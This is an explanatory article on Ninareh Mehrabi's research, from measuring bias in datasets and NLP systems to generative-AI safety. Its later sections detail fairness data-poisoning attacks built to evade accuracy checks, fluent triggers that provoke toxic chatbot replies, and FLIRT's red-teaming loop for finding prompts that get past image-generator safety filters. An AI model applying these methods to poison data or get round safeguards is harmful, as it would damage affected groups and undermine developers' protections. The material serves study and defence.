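# Ninareh Mehrabi's research from algorithmic fairness to generative AI safety

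## Who is Ninareh Mehrabi, and what has she found about bias in AI?

Ninareh Mehrabi is a computer scientist who studies unfair treatment by machine-learning systems and harmful output from generative models. Her early papers, from her years at the University of Southern California (USC), mostly measure bias in datasets and in the models that learn from them. Her later papers increasingly focus on safety, covering attacks that provoke a model into harmful output and defenses against those attacks. She has also continued to work on bias, with a paper on the subject as late as October 2025.

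Her field moved the same way. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), a retrospective that Mehrabi co-wrote, classifies all 144 proceedings papers of TrustNLP, a yearly workshop on trustworthy language technology that she helps organize. Papers on ethics and safety rose from none in 2021 to nine in 2026. Papers on fairness stayed between two and seven a year, which the retrospective describes as stable, but the workshop grew from 8 papers to 41, so their share fell from a quarter to about a seventh. The safety count is less reliable than the fairness count because the human annotator and the two language models that labeled the papers agreed only moderately on which ones belonged in the safety category.

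Mehrabi earned her first degree at USC and stayed for a doctorate at its Information Sciences Institute, where Aram Galstyan and Fred Morstatter advised her. A biography on the conference-talk site Underline mentions an Amazon fellowship for 2021–2022. She then took a postdoctoral position at Amazon Alexa AI and, according to her web page, later became an applied scientist at Amazon AGI. Her papers listed Meta as her employer by October 2025, and *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero et al., 2026) is a March 2026 red-teaming paper from Meta Superintelligence Labs.

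In an interview with USC CAIS, the university's center for AI in society, Mehrabi called herself "an advocate for diversity and inclusion" and said that, in industry or academia, she most wanted her research to have an effect. She was looking for a faculty post at the time. In *Cloudwalkers cast highlight*, a notice for a filmed interview about AI in the courtroom, Gruet traces her interest in engineering to teaching robots to play soccer and describes her research at the institute as fighting bias against people with disabilities and people of color. Her technical positions are in her papers, but nearly all of these have several authors, so the claims belong to the teams.

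### Terms and measures

A protected attribute is a trait, such as gender or race, on which decisions should not discriminate. Decisions can still discriminate after the attribute is deleted from the data. In *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019) give the example of a lender that uses zip codes, which look neutral but correlate with race.

Representational harm is harm done by demeaning or stereotyping a group, even when no loan or job is involved. Toxicity is rude, disrespectful or hateful language, which the papers discussed here usually score with an automatic classifier. Robustness is how well a model keeps a desired property, such as accuracy, fairness or safe output, when something disturbs its data or inputs. Red teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model produce harmful output, so that developers can fix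 the faults.

Two measures of unfair decisions recur in this work. In both, Ŷ = 1 means a favorable prediction and Y = 1 means a favorable true label, such as "will repay the loan".

Statistical parity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)

Equal opportunity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

An invented example shows how much two fairness measures can differ. In group A, 100 people apply for a loan and 60 of them are qualified. The lender approves 50, of whom 45 are qualified. In group B, 100 people apply and 40 are qualified. The lender approves 30, all of them qualified. The statistical parity difference, which compares approval rates for all applicants, is 50/100 − 30/100 = 0.20. The equal opportunity difference, which compares approval rates for qualified applicants only, is 45/60 − 30/40 = 0. Which measure matters more depends largely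 on why fewer people in group B count as qualified and whether the test of qualification was fair, and neither formula includes that information.

A third definition in the survey, equalized odds, also compares approval rates among unqualified applicants. The lender fails it by approving 5 of the 40 unqualified people in group A and none of the 60 in group B.

When groups differ in their share of qualified people, a useful predictor cannot satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds. Suppose 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B are qualified, and a lender satisfies equalized odds by approving a share t of qualified applicants and a share f of unqualified ones in both groups. Group A then has an approval rate of 0.6t + 0.4f and group B a rate of 0.4t + 0.6f. Statistical parity requires these rates to be equal, but they differ by 0.2(t − f), which is zero only if t = f. In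 that case the lender approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about who will repay.

Mehrabi and colleagues report a related proof, by other researchers, that two fairness requirements cannot both hold outside special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with identical base rates. The first, calibration, is that a given risk score means the same probability in every group. The second, balance, is that people with the same true outcome receive the same average score whatever their group. Mehrabi and colleagues advise choosing a definition of fairness to suit the application. They also cite work in which a fairness constraint, over time, left the group it was meant to protect worse off.

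### The 2019 survey

The survey is Mehrabi's best-known work, and researchers have cited it thousands of times. It defines fairness in decision-making as the absence of prejudice or favoritism toward an individual or group based on their traits. The early version lists 23 types of bias and ten definitions of fairness, then reviews attempts to correct bias in classification, clustering, translation and other branches of machine learning.

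The main idea of "A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning" is a loop in which a model learns from data, its output shapes what people see and do, and their behavior becomes data for the next model. Measurement bias arises between data and algorithm. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, used a person's prior arrests and the arrests of friends and family as a proxy for risk. Because police patrol minority communities more heavily, arrests there overstate how dangerous people are. Presentation bias arises between algorithm and user, because people can click only on what a web page shows them. Social bias arises between user and data. For example, someone who meant to give a product a low rating may see that others rated it highly, decide that the low score is too harsh and raise it, and the raised score then goes into the dataset.

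The early text of Mehrabi's survey presents the 23 types of bias as one numbered list and assigns them to the arrows of the loop only in a diagram. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) describes her survey as dividing them into three groups named for the arrows: Data to Algorithm, Algorithm to User, and User to Data. In either form, the sorting is a matter of judgment, as Mehrabi and her co-authors warn that the types are intertwined and say they placed each where they thought it had the most effect. In practice, cleaning a dataset once may not be enough, because the deployed model keeps producing new data.

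The survey already mentions safety, but only in passing. Its section on real-world cases begins with the statement that "safety and fairness constraints have become a huge issue" for researchers and engineers, then lists courts, medicine, child welfare and autonomous vehicles. The discussion that follows is about fairness.

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski extended the loop. They describe more than forty sources of bias across six stages of a research project, from literature review to publication, and add two arrows. User to User covers, for instance, a researcher who passes a prejudice on to readers, and Data to User covers an analyst who mistakes a correlation for a cause. They also argue that machine learning researchers commonly treat bias as a question of fairness and neglect its older meaning of systematic error, and that an error is hard to reduce without knowing its source.

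As a criticism of this survey in particular, that seems only partly fair. Its list includes omitted variable bias, funding bias and the confusion of correlation with causation, all of which can spoil a study that has nothing to do with protected groups, and Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski themselves cite the survey for a definition of bias as systematic error. There is still a real disagreement underneath. They hold that a true and well-measured difference between populations is no bias, however unfair it may be. The survey counts as historical bias a 2018 image search for women CEOs that returned few women, when women ran only 5% of Fortune 500 companies. The search was accurate, and the survey leaves open whether it ought to reflect that reality. (The later authors keep historical bias in their own catalog too, so their line is not a clean one.)

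### Names and stereotypes

Mehrabi's own studies of language technology test particular points on the loop. In *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, presented at a 2020 conference, Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019) examined named entity recognition, the task of finding names in text and labeling each as a person, a place and so on. They put US baby names from 1880 to 2018 into nine templates, including the bare name, "<name> is going to school" and "<name> is a person". Then they ran five models on the resulting text: Flair, CoreNLP 3.9, and the small, medium and large versions of spaCy 2.1.

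The basic error rate is the share of names that a model fails to label as a person. The team divided these errors into wrong labels and missing labels. They computed each rate twice, once counting every name equally and once weighting names by how many babies received them, and compared the results for female and male names, following the idea of statistical parity. On the template "<name> is a person", female names had the higher error rate in every weighted comparison and in all but four marginal unweighted ones. The weighted result matters more because it shows that the errors affected common names. Flair labeled Charlotte, the name of 12,940 girls born in 2018, as a location. The most common male name it got wrong was Christian, given to 6,509 boys.

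Newer versions of the software were not always better. The error rate of spaCy's medium model rose from version 2.0 to 2.1, on average twice as much for female names as for male names. CoreNLP 3.9 left fewer names unlabeled than version 3.8 but mislabeled more of them. Charlotte, for example, went from "location" to "city". Mehrabi and her coauthors call this version bias.

They also looked for a cause in two standard training collections, CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes-5. Female names make up 62% of the distinct names in the baby-name records but only 42% of those that appear in the training text. This difference may well explain part of the gap, but the team did not retrain a model on balanced names. Confusion with place names may also contribute, since Flair's five most frequent mistakes on female names (Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora) all involve names that are also places.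 The team acknowledges that nine templates are not representative of real text. The systems are also old, so their error rates don't show how current models perform, though the benchmark can run on any of them.

In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) turned from errors to representational harm in commonsense knowledge bases, which are collections of everyday facts that developers feed to language systems. ConceptNet stores many of its facts as crowdsourced triples, and GenericsKB consists of sentences from the web. Both present some prejudices as facts, as in the ConceptNet triple that relates "lawyer" to "dishonest". The team listed 329 target groups by origin, gender, religion and profession, and collected more than 100,000 ConceptNet triples and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences that mention them.

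For each group, they calculated the percentages of statements with a negative and a positive slant. They counted both as overgeneralization, following the survey's position that both favoritism and prejudice are unfair. They labeled the statements with two classifiers, one for sentiment and one for regard, the social esteem a sentence expresses toward a group. They masked the group's name first so that a classifier's own bias would not affect the label.

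Measured by sentiment, 4.5% of statements in ConceptNet and 36.5% in GenericsKB were slanted. Measured by regard, the figures were 3.4% and 38.6%. For some groups, the share of statements with negative regard reached 17% in ConceptNet and 100% in GenericsKB.

These numbers should be read with some caution. When the team paid people to label a sample, the regard classifier caught most of the statements the annotators considered prejudiced, but they agreed with only about a third of the statements it flagged as prejudiced. The annotators also didn't agree especially well with each other. A rate of 100% for a single group is probably best read as a sign that something is wrong in its entries.

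Models that learned from ConceptNet had the same problem. COMeT, a 2019 system that generates new commonsense facts, produced triples linking Muslims to terrorism and Mexicans to poverty. On average, about 25% of its triples about a religious group expressed negative regard. A story generator gave some religious groups negative associations in up to 60% of its output.

As a remedy, the team removed every triple that either classifier had labeled positive or negative and retrained COMeT on the rest. Human judges then rated 60.5% of its output as neutral, up from 55.8%, but the quality score for its triples fell from 55.8 to 49.9. This is a poor trade-off, and the team acknowledges that better methods are needed. Low precision is a plausible reason for the loss in quality, since a filter that flags many harmless statements also throws away useful knowledge.

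### Pronouns and benchmarks

At Amazon, Mehrabi began working on generative models and red teaming while continuing to study bias. In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) asked why language models misuse neopronouns such as "xe" and "zir", which some people use in place of "he" or "she". Scarce training data was the known explanation, and the team traced part of the mechanism to tokenization, the step that splits text into the units a model processes.

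The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary by merging the pairs of adjacent characters or fragments that occur together most often. Frequent words become single tokens, while rare ones remain split into several. For example, "her" is one token, but "xir" becomes "x" and "ir". Across all their grammatical forms, "he" and "she" average 1.20 tokens per word, and the neopronouns average 1.87. A model therefore has to learn "xir" from fragments that also appear in many unrelated words.

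To measure the effect, the team tested Pythia, a family of open language models from 2023, on sentences that introduce a person with their pronouns and then leave a blank for one. Across four sizes, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the models chose the correct pronoun 73% to 97% of the time for "he", 56% to 76% for "she", and less than 1% for "xe". When given versions of a sentence with and without a word such as "the" or "those" before the pronoun, the models chose an ungrammatical version for "xe" in 85% to 95% of cases. Models that made more grammatical errors with a pronoun also tended to misgender more.

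The proposed fix, pronoun tokenization parity, gives each form of the neopronoun its own token and then trains the model further on text that contains it. This training brought accuracy to 14.1% with standard tokenization and to as much as 58.4% with the new tokens. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the tokenization and the behavior changed with it. In three quarters of the models, training only the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into numbers, worked better than training the whole network. Even the best result leaves about four in ten answers wrong, and these models are far smaller than any current commercial system, so the figures do not carry over to the chatbots people use now.

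Mehrabi was at Meta by the time of *Breaking the Benchmark* (Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2025), on which she is the last author. The paper examines whether models that do well on a public test of bias are fair or have merely learned the test. The test, BBQ, is a set of questions about short scenes. The team used only scenes that do not contain the answer, such as one that mentions two people, followed by a question about which of them did something discreditable. A fair model should decline to choose, so the team measured the share of decisive responses, in which the model picks someone anyway.

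The team drew about 1,200 items on heavily studied categories (gender, race, religion and nationality) and 1,200 on less studied ones (age, disability, appearance and socioeconomic status). A language model simplified each scene, varied the groups in it and expanded it into four longer, realistic scenarios. The team kept a scenario only when three other models agreed that the question still had no answer. It also reworded the questions.

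Together, the two changes raised the average share of decisive responses across eight models from 23.8% to 54.0% on the well-studied attributes and from 29.6% to 60.8% on the others. Most of the increase came from the new scenarios. Rewording the question alone raised the average for well-studied attributes only to 26.6%.

| Model | Well-studied: original | Well-studied: altered | Less-studied: original | Less-studied: altered |
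|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-r1-14B | 34.6% | 52.8% | 52.0% | 53.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 7.2% | 63.2% | 14.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2-27B | 10.2% | 54.6% | 18.4% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 14.5% | 60.1% | 12.8% | 70.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8% | 69.6% | 33.7% | 77.0% |
| OLMo 2-13B | 71.2% | 87.5% | 81.7% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.5% | 18.2% | 8.5% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.1% | 26.3% | 15.3% | 33.6% |

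Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues say they treat fairness as a robustness property, meaning that a model is fair only if it stays fair when the wording changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Phi-4 was the clearest failure of the eight models. It was among the most cautious on the original questions about well-studied attributes, but on the altered ones it chose someone in nearly two out of three cases.

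The cause of the rise is less clear. Memorization of BBQ would produce it, but so would a general tendency to guess when a story is long and detailed, and the experiment does not separate the two. A decisive answer also isn't necessarily a stereotyped one, since the measure counts any choice of person. There is some doubt about the scenarios too, because two people who labeled a sample of 600 disagreed with the automatic judges on 11% to 29% of items, depending on the annotator and the kind of attribute. Where a scenario did contain the answer, a decisive response was correct, so the true increase may be smaller than 30 points. The models were small even for 2025, and the largest open one had 27 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 had the two lowest rates on the altered questions.

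## How did she move from measuring bias to attacking and defending models?

Five years before the benchmark study, Mehrabi was already treating fairness as a robustness property, though she was then studying deliberate attacks. In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) noted that research on attacks against machine learning had mostly examined damage to accuracy, and argued that an attacker may prefer to damage fairness. An attacker might make a government agency's model look biased to discredit it, or bias a lender's model for profit. Robustness tests that measure only accuracy could miss both attacks, so the team wanted them to measure fairness too. In their ethics statement, they describe fairness and adversarial machine learning as fields with "major safety, security, and ethics implications".

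Other researchers have since adopted the category. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists fairness attacks separately from attacks on performance and robustness. Treating fairness as a robustness property doesn't ensure that a model is fair, because a robust model can preserve the unfairness it started with. It also doesn't help researchers choose between measures of fairness.

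### Two ways to poison a dataset

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Mehrabi's team proposed two attacks, both of which add examples.

The influence attack adapts an earlier attack on accuracy by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. The attacker takes one favorably labeled person from the advantaged group and one unfavorably labeled person from the disadvantaged group, and copies them until they reach a chosen share of the data. The attacker then repeatedly trains a model on the mixture and shifts the copies in whatever direction raises this loss:

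Attacker's loss = accuracy loss + λ × fairness loss

Fairness loss = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

The accuracy loss grows as the model misclassifies more people, whatever their group. In the fairness loss, zᵢ is person i's protected attribute written as a number, and z̄ is its average over all N people. The term d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the side where the model makes favorable predictions and negative on the other. The whole expression is a covariance, which is large when the two groups lie mostly on opposite sides of the boundary. The attacker uses λ to weight the fairness loss relative to the accuracy loss.

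In an invented example, two men (z = 1) are at distances 2 and 1, and two women (z = 0) are at −1 and −2. The average of z is 0.5, and the covariance is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If the women were also at 2 and 1, the covariance would be zero. The formula ignores true labels, so it targets statistical parity more directly than equal opportunity. It comes from work on fair classification by Zafar and colleagues, who constrained the covariance to keep a model fair, whereas the attack maximizes it.

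In the anchoring attack, the attacker picks an advantaged person with an unfavorable label and a disadvantaged person with a favorable one, then adds false training examples close to each target, with the target's group but the opposite label. Training on these examples shifts the model's decision boundary, which changes its predictions for people who resemble the two targets. The attacker can choose targets at random or look for those with the largest number of similar neighbors. The attack needs no special loss function and is considerably faster than the influence attack, but the attacker can't control the balance between harm to fairness and harm to accuracy.

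The team tried both attacks on three datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. The models predicted whether a person had good or bad credit (German Credit), whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years (COMPAS), and whether a person had ever used cocaine (a drug consumption survey). The team compared the two attacks with Koh's attack on accuracy and with a loss that Solans, Biggio and Castillo had designed to harm fairness.

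Koh's attack was very effective at causing errors but had little effect on statistical parity or equal opportunity, plausibly because errors spread across both groups need not widen the gap between them. The influence attack on fairness damaged fairness the most, and the anchoring attacks did more damage than the Solans loss in most cases. The comparison with the Solans loss is slightly inexact because the team ran it inside Koh's procedure rather than in its original attack. Raising λ made the models more unfair, and at low values the influence attack behaved much like Koh's.

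### How well the attacks hold up

Other researchers had trouble repeating the work. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, could not reproduce the results from the paper alone and found it difficult even with the published code. After rewriting parts of the code and making numerous assumptions, they found support for three of the five main claims. They also found that changing the rule for stopping the attacks changed how effective the attacks were. Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022) titled their study *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of ’Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks’*, using the "[¬Re]" label with which the journal ReScience C marks failed replications.

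Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, whose study has the same title as Tafuro's, reported more positive results. In their tests, both attacks harmed fairness more than competing attacks did, and λ controlled the influence attack as described. They also reversed the sign of λ so that the examples added by the influence attack reduce a dataset's bias. At some value of λ, the measured gap reaches zero. They call the result a perfectly fair system, but that can only be true by the measure they used.

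The damage from anchoring depends heavily on the type of model. In *Adversarial Bias* (2025), Chan and Tong ran the attacks against four types of model on the same three datasets. They added one poisoned example for every clean one, generated 100 candidate datasets and kept the one that made the model most unfair. The table shows how much the random version of the attack changed the statistical parity difference.

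| Model | German Credit | Drug consumption | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | +0.046 | +0.340 | +0.259 |
| Logistic regression | +0.372 | +0.385 | +0.608 |
| Decision tree | −0.041 | +0.027 | −0.057 |
| Nearest neighbors | −0.083 | +0.035 | +0.044 |

Logistic regression, which draws one straight boundary through the data, worsened most. Decision trees and nearest-neighbor models barely changed, and in three cases they became fairer. Both base each prediction on a small region of the data, so the false labels may affect only predictions near where the attacker put them.

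Chan and Tong also tried keeping whichever poisoned dataset best preserved accuracy. On COMPAS, logistic regression then lost only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, while the gap between men and women still widened by 0.155. This is good evidence for the original argument, since a developer who checked only accuracy probably wouldn't notice the attack. Chan and Tong's own attack adds relabeled examples that push the model toward predicting from gender alone. It worked on decision trees too, but it lowered their accuracy by more than 20 points, which would be much harder to overlook.

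### Defenses against fairness poisoning

Mehrabi's team tested no defense, so the paper doesn't show whether existing defenses against accuracy attacks would also stop attacks on fairness. The attack does adjust its poisoned examples to pass an anomaly detector, which removes training examples unusually far from the rest.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* that ordinary filters are inadequate against such attacks. They designed a new attack whose false examples look normal among all examples with the same label, but are easier to spot within a subgroup that shares both the label and the protected attribute. Their defense, Robust Fair Classification, therefore checks each subgroup separately. It finds the direction in which the subgroup's data vary most, temporarily removes the examples farthest along it, retrains the model, and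 measures accuracy and fairness on clean data. After testing every subgroup, it keeps the removal that helped most and repeats the process.

On census data with no attack, a classifier trained to be fair had an equal opportunity difference of about 0.04 between men and women. When the attacker added poisoned examples equal to 15% of the clean data, the difference rose to 0.22. A standard filter, SEVER, reduced it to 0.09, and the new defense reduced it to 0.05 with better accuracy. The defense needs validation data that the attacker has not touched. Xu and colleagues tested it only on linear classifiers and did not test it against Mehrabi's two attacks.

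Filtering can also hurt the people whom fairness measures are meant to protect. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning defenses for image classifiers tend to discard genuine examples from small groups because, like poisoned examples, they are unusual. In one case, accuracy on the worst-served group was 55% when the defense spared minority examples and 41% when it removed them. A worse problem came from some training methods that help small groups by giving extra weight to examples that a model finds hard to learn. These methods also amplified the poison, in one case raising an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem. The defense by Xu and colleagues may avoid some of this by comparing people only within their own group, but it requires group labels, which many datasets lack.

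The newest work concerns federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack by a dishonest participant. *Fairis* (2026) reports that this attack increased disparity by up to 90% and that FairFed, an existing method for combining updates fairly, did not contain it. The paper proposes a new rule for weighting updates, also called Fairis, that provably limits each participant's influence on the result. It presents the rule as the first known one built to resist fairness poisoning. Fairis protects participants who train together, whereas Mehrabi's team studied a single poisoned dataset.

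### From unfair decisions to toxic replies

In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) applied similar thinking to chatbots. They describe a family of attacks on "ethical concerns" that includes making a model's predictions unfair, as in the poisoning paper, and making a model produce biased or toxic text. This grouping connects her work on fairness to her work on safety, but only loosely, because anyone can judge a single toxic reply, while a gap between groups appears only across many decisions. The chatbot attack also comes through a user's message rather than the training data.

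Earlier automatic attacks used strings of nonsense words, which a filter can catch easily. The team looked for remarks that fit the conversation and still drew a toxic reply. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. The nonsense attacks scored about 10 million, the new remarks about 160 and ordinary conversation about 39.

The target was the small version of DialoGPT, an early open chatbot model from Microsoft. In 100 conversations, half on neutral topics and half on sensitive ones, the attacker made one such remark on the third turn. Human raters judged the reply toxic about 20% of the time, and neutral topics did not lower that rate. The researchers' attacks by hand succeeded 10% of the time. Chatbot developers now train their models to avoid toxic replies, so neither figure is a good guide to current systems. FLIRT, Mehrabi's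 later red-teaming method, searches for harmful outputs more efficiently.

"Imperceptible" in the title means that the remarks are fluent and relevant, so a filter for strange text is unlikely to catch them. But the most effective version of the attack chose the most toxic remark available, and the version that chose the least toxic one worked worst, so a filter for toxic input might have stopped many of the successful attacks.

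The defense works in a loop:

1. A toxicity classifier, Toxic-bert, checks the chatbot's reply before the user sees it.
2. If the reply is toxic, an interpretability tool finds the word in it that did most to cause that verdict.
3. A second tool traces this word back to the word in the user's message that did most to produce it.
4. The system masks that word in the message, and the chatbot generates a new reply.
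5. Toxic-bert checks the new reply. If it is still toxic, the system masks another word and tries again.

The defense stopped 100% of the toxic replies as measured by Toxic-bert, but that score was close to guaranteed because the defense repeats until Toxic-bert accepts the reply. Masking one word was usually enough. A simpler defense that changes the subject also scored 100%, but human raters, who judged only 27 conversations for each defense, found its replies much less relevant. Masking the word that the attack had started from, which a real defender would not know, stopped only 75% of toxic replies to the strongest attack, probably because other words in the message also triggered toxic replies. Against attacks that the researchers wrote by hand, one round of the defense reduced toxic replies by 70%.

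The team then tried the method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection known to draw toxic text from models. One round of the defense reduced the number of toxic outputs by 81% according to Toxic-bert, 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to a third tool, Safety classifier.

Part of this gap probably comes from the first step of the loop, because the defense acts only on outputs that Toxic-bert flags, and Toxic-bert is the least sensitive of the three classifiers. Suppose it flags 1,000 outputs and a stricter classifier flags the same 1,000 plus 1,500 more. Even if the defense repaired all 1,000, the number flagged by the stricter classifier would fall by only 40%. The defense may also remove the words that raise Toxic-bert's score but leave an output that other classifiers still flag. The experiment does not separate the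 two causes. Perspective API agreed most closely with human judgment, so 31% is likely a better guide than 81% to what a reader would notice.

Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on single words may fail when a sentence is offensive as a whole but contains no clearly toxic word. The defense also requires a model whose workings can be inspected, or a similar model as a substitute.

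### Tracing unfair decisions to their inputs

As a precedent for using interpretability in this way, the chatbot paper cites Mehrabi's earlier work on bias. In *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) built a classifier that gives each input feature an attention weight, which sets how much the feature contributes to the decision. To find out which features cause unfairness, they set one weight at a time to zero and measured the change:

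Effect of feature k = SPD(original model) − SPD(model with feature k's weight at zero)

Here SPD is the absolute value of the statistical parity difference. A positive result means the gap shrinks without the feature, so the feature contributes to unfairness. The method then reduces the weights of all such features without retraining the model, and a user can choose how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

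A test on artificial data shows why this is more useful than deleting the protected attribute. The team created a protected attribute and a second feature that correlated with both the attribute and the correct answer. Removing the attribute made little difference, while removing the second feature greatly reduced both bias and accuracy.

The team also trained a model to tell nurses from dentists by their short biographies. Among actual nurses, the rate of correct predictions differed by 0.191 between women and men. Reducing the weights of gendered words, such as "she", cut this gap to 0.025, while deleting those words before training cut it only to 0.062. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 95.1% with reduced weights and to 94.6% with deletion. The gap for dentists, already small, fell from 0.047 to 0.020.

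Like the attention method, the chatbot defense finds the responsible input and reduces its influence, but it works on one reply at a time rather than a whole set of decisions. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain what a model does. That doubt applies less to the attention method's results than to most, because the team changed the weights and measured the effect. Mehrabi and colleagues warn that a malicious user could manipulate the same weights to produce unfair decisions or false explanations, and they leave the robustness of their method to future work.

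## How does her red-teaming method FLIRT work, and who uses it?

Mehrabi's 2022 attack on chatbots found trigger words slowly, by replacing one token after another. In *FLIRT* (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming), Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) proposed a search that takes less computation. It uses in-context learning, which steers a language model with examples in its prompt, without retraining it. The team, then at Amazon, posted the paper in 2023 and presented it at the EMNLP conference in 2024.

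In-context learning works because language models tend to continue a pattern. A model that reads an instruction to write restaurant reviews, followed by four sample reviews, will probably write a fifth in the same manner. Other samples would lead to a different fifth review. FLIRT changes the samples as it goes along, and one round has four steps:

1. The red model, which writes the test prompts, reads an instruction and four examples and writes a new prompt like them.
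2. The target model, the one under test, responds with an image or a text.
3. Classifiers estimate the probability that the response is harmful.
4. If a classifier puts that probability above 0.5, the attempt counts as a success, and the new prompt may replace one of the four examples.

People write only the instruction and the first four examples, called seeds. They need to see the target's outputs but not its internal workings, so they can also test commercial models that outsiders can't inspect. In the main experiments, the red model was GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers judged the images: NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which detects offensive content more broadly. The team ran 1,000 rounds with each of three sets of seeds.

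### Four rules for replacing an example

The team compared four rules for step 4:

- **First in, first out.** The new prompt joins the end of the list and the oldest example leaves. After four successes no seed remains, and the search may drift away from what the testers wanted to examine.
- **Last in, first out.** The new prompt replaces the most recent example, and the other three never change. This keeps the search close to its seeds.
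- **Scoring.** The new prompt replaces an example only if the list as a whole then scores higher.
- **Scoring with last in, first out.** Only the most recent example can leave, and only if the new prompt improves the score. After several rounds without a change, the rule forces one.

The score of a list X is a weighted sum:

Score(X) = λ₁O₁(X) + λ₂O₂(X) + … + λₙOₙ(X)

Each O is an objective and each λ is its weight. The attack effectiveness objective adds up the two classifiers' probabilities for every example in the list. After each success, the scoring rule compares the current list with the four lists made by replacing one example with the new prompt, and keeps the best of the five.

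In a hypothetical case, the examples score 1.6, 1.2, 0.5 and 1.4, from oldest to newest, out of a possible 2. A new prompt gets 0.7 from one classifier and 0.2 from the other, for a total of 0.9. Scoring replaces the 0.5 example with the new prompt, which raises the list's total from 4.7 to 5.1. Any other replacement would lower the total, so with this objective the rule only has to compare the new prompt with the weakest example. First in, first out would discard the 1.6 and leave a total of 4.0. Last in, first out would discard the 1.4 and leave 4.2. The combined rule would compare the new prompt with the newest example and leave the list unchanged, because 0.9 is lower than 1.4.

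A diversity objective makes the comparison harder because it adds up how much each pair of examples differs in meaning. Suppose the new prompt nearly copies the example that scored 1.2, and replacing the 0.5 example with it would reduce the diversity total by 0.9. With a weight of 0.5 on diversity, the change gains 0.4 in effectiveness and loses 0.45 in diversity, so the rule keeps the old list. Another objective favors prompts that look innocuous, to test whether a filter that reads only the prompt is enough protection.

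### Results on early models

The team tested FLIRT on Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator from 2022, and on four versions of it with increasing protection against unsafe images. They compared it with an earlier method by Perez and colleagues, which generates 1,000 prompts without examples, draws examples from them, favoring those that scored well, and uses these to write 1,000 new prompts. That method improves its examples only once, whereas FLIRT can do so after every success.

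The table gives attack effectiveness, the share of attempts that produced an image a classifier labeled harmful. The share of prompts that were unique is in parentheses.

| Target | First in, first out | Last in, first out | Scoring | Scoring with last in, first out | Perez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | 54.2% (40.3%) | 63.1% (94.2%) | 85.2% (57.1%) | 69.7% (97.3%) | 33.6% (97.8%) |
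| Weak protection | 61.6% (46.9%) | 61.3% (96.6%) | 79.4% (71.6%) | 68.2% (97.1%) | 34.4% (97.3%) |
| Medium protection | 54.7% (66.8%) | 49.8% (96.8%) | 90.8% (30.8%) | 56.3% (95.1%) | 23.9% (98.7%) |
| Strong protection | 67.3% (33.3%) | 38.8% (96.3%) | 84.6% (38.1%) | 41.8% (91.9%) | 18.6% (99.1%) |
| Maximum protection | 46.7% (47.3%) | 33.3% (97.2%) | 41.0% (88.8%) | 34.6% (96.8%) | 14.1% (98.0%) |

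The team also tested FLIRT on a text model, GPT-Neo, using a toxicity classifier to evaluate the outputs. Scoring with last in, first out did best, at 52.4%, compared with 9.9% for the earlier method. These results are historical, since GPT-Neo dates from 2021 and had no training to refuse harmful requests, and image generators have changed a great deal since 2022.

Much of scoring's lead comes from repetition. Once the red model finds a prompt that works well, the scoring rule keeps it among the examples, and the red model writes it again. In a test that used BLOOM, another open model, as the red model, scoring reached 86.6% on the weakly protected version, but only 3.9% of the prompts were unique, or about 39 in 1,000 rounds.

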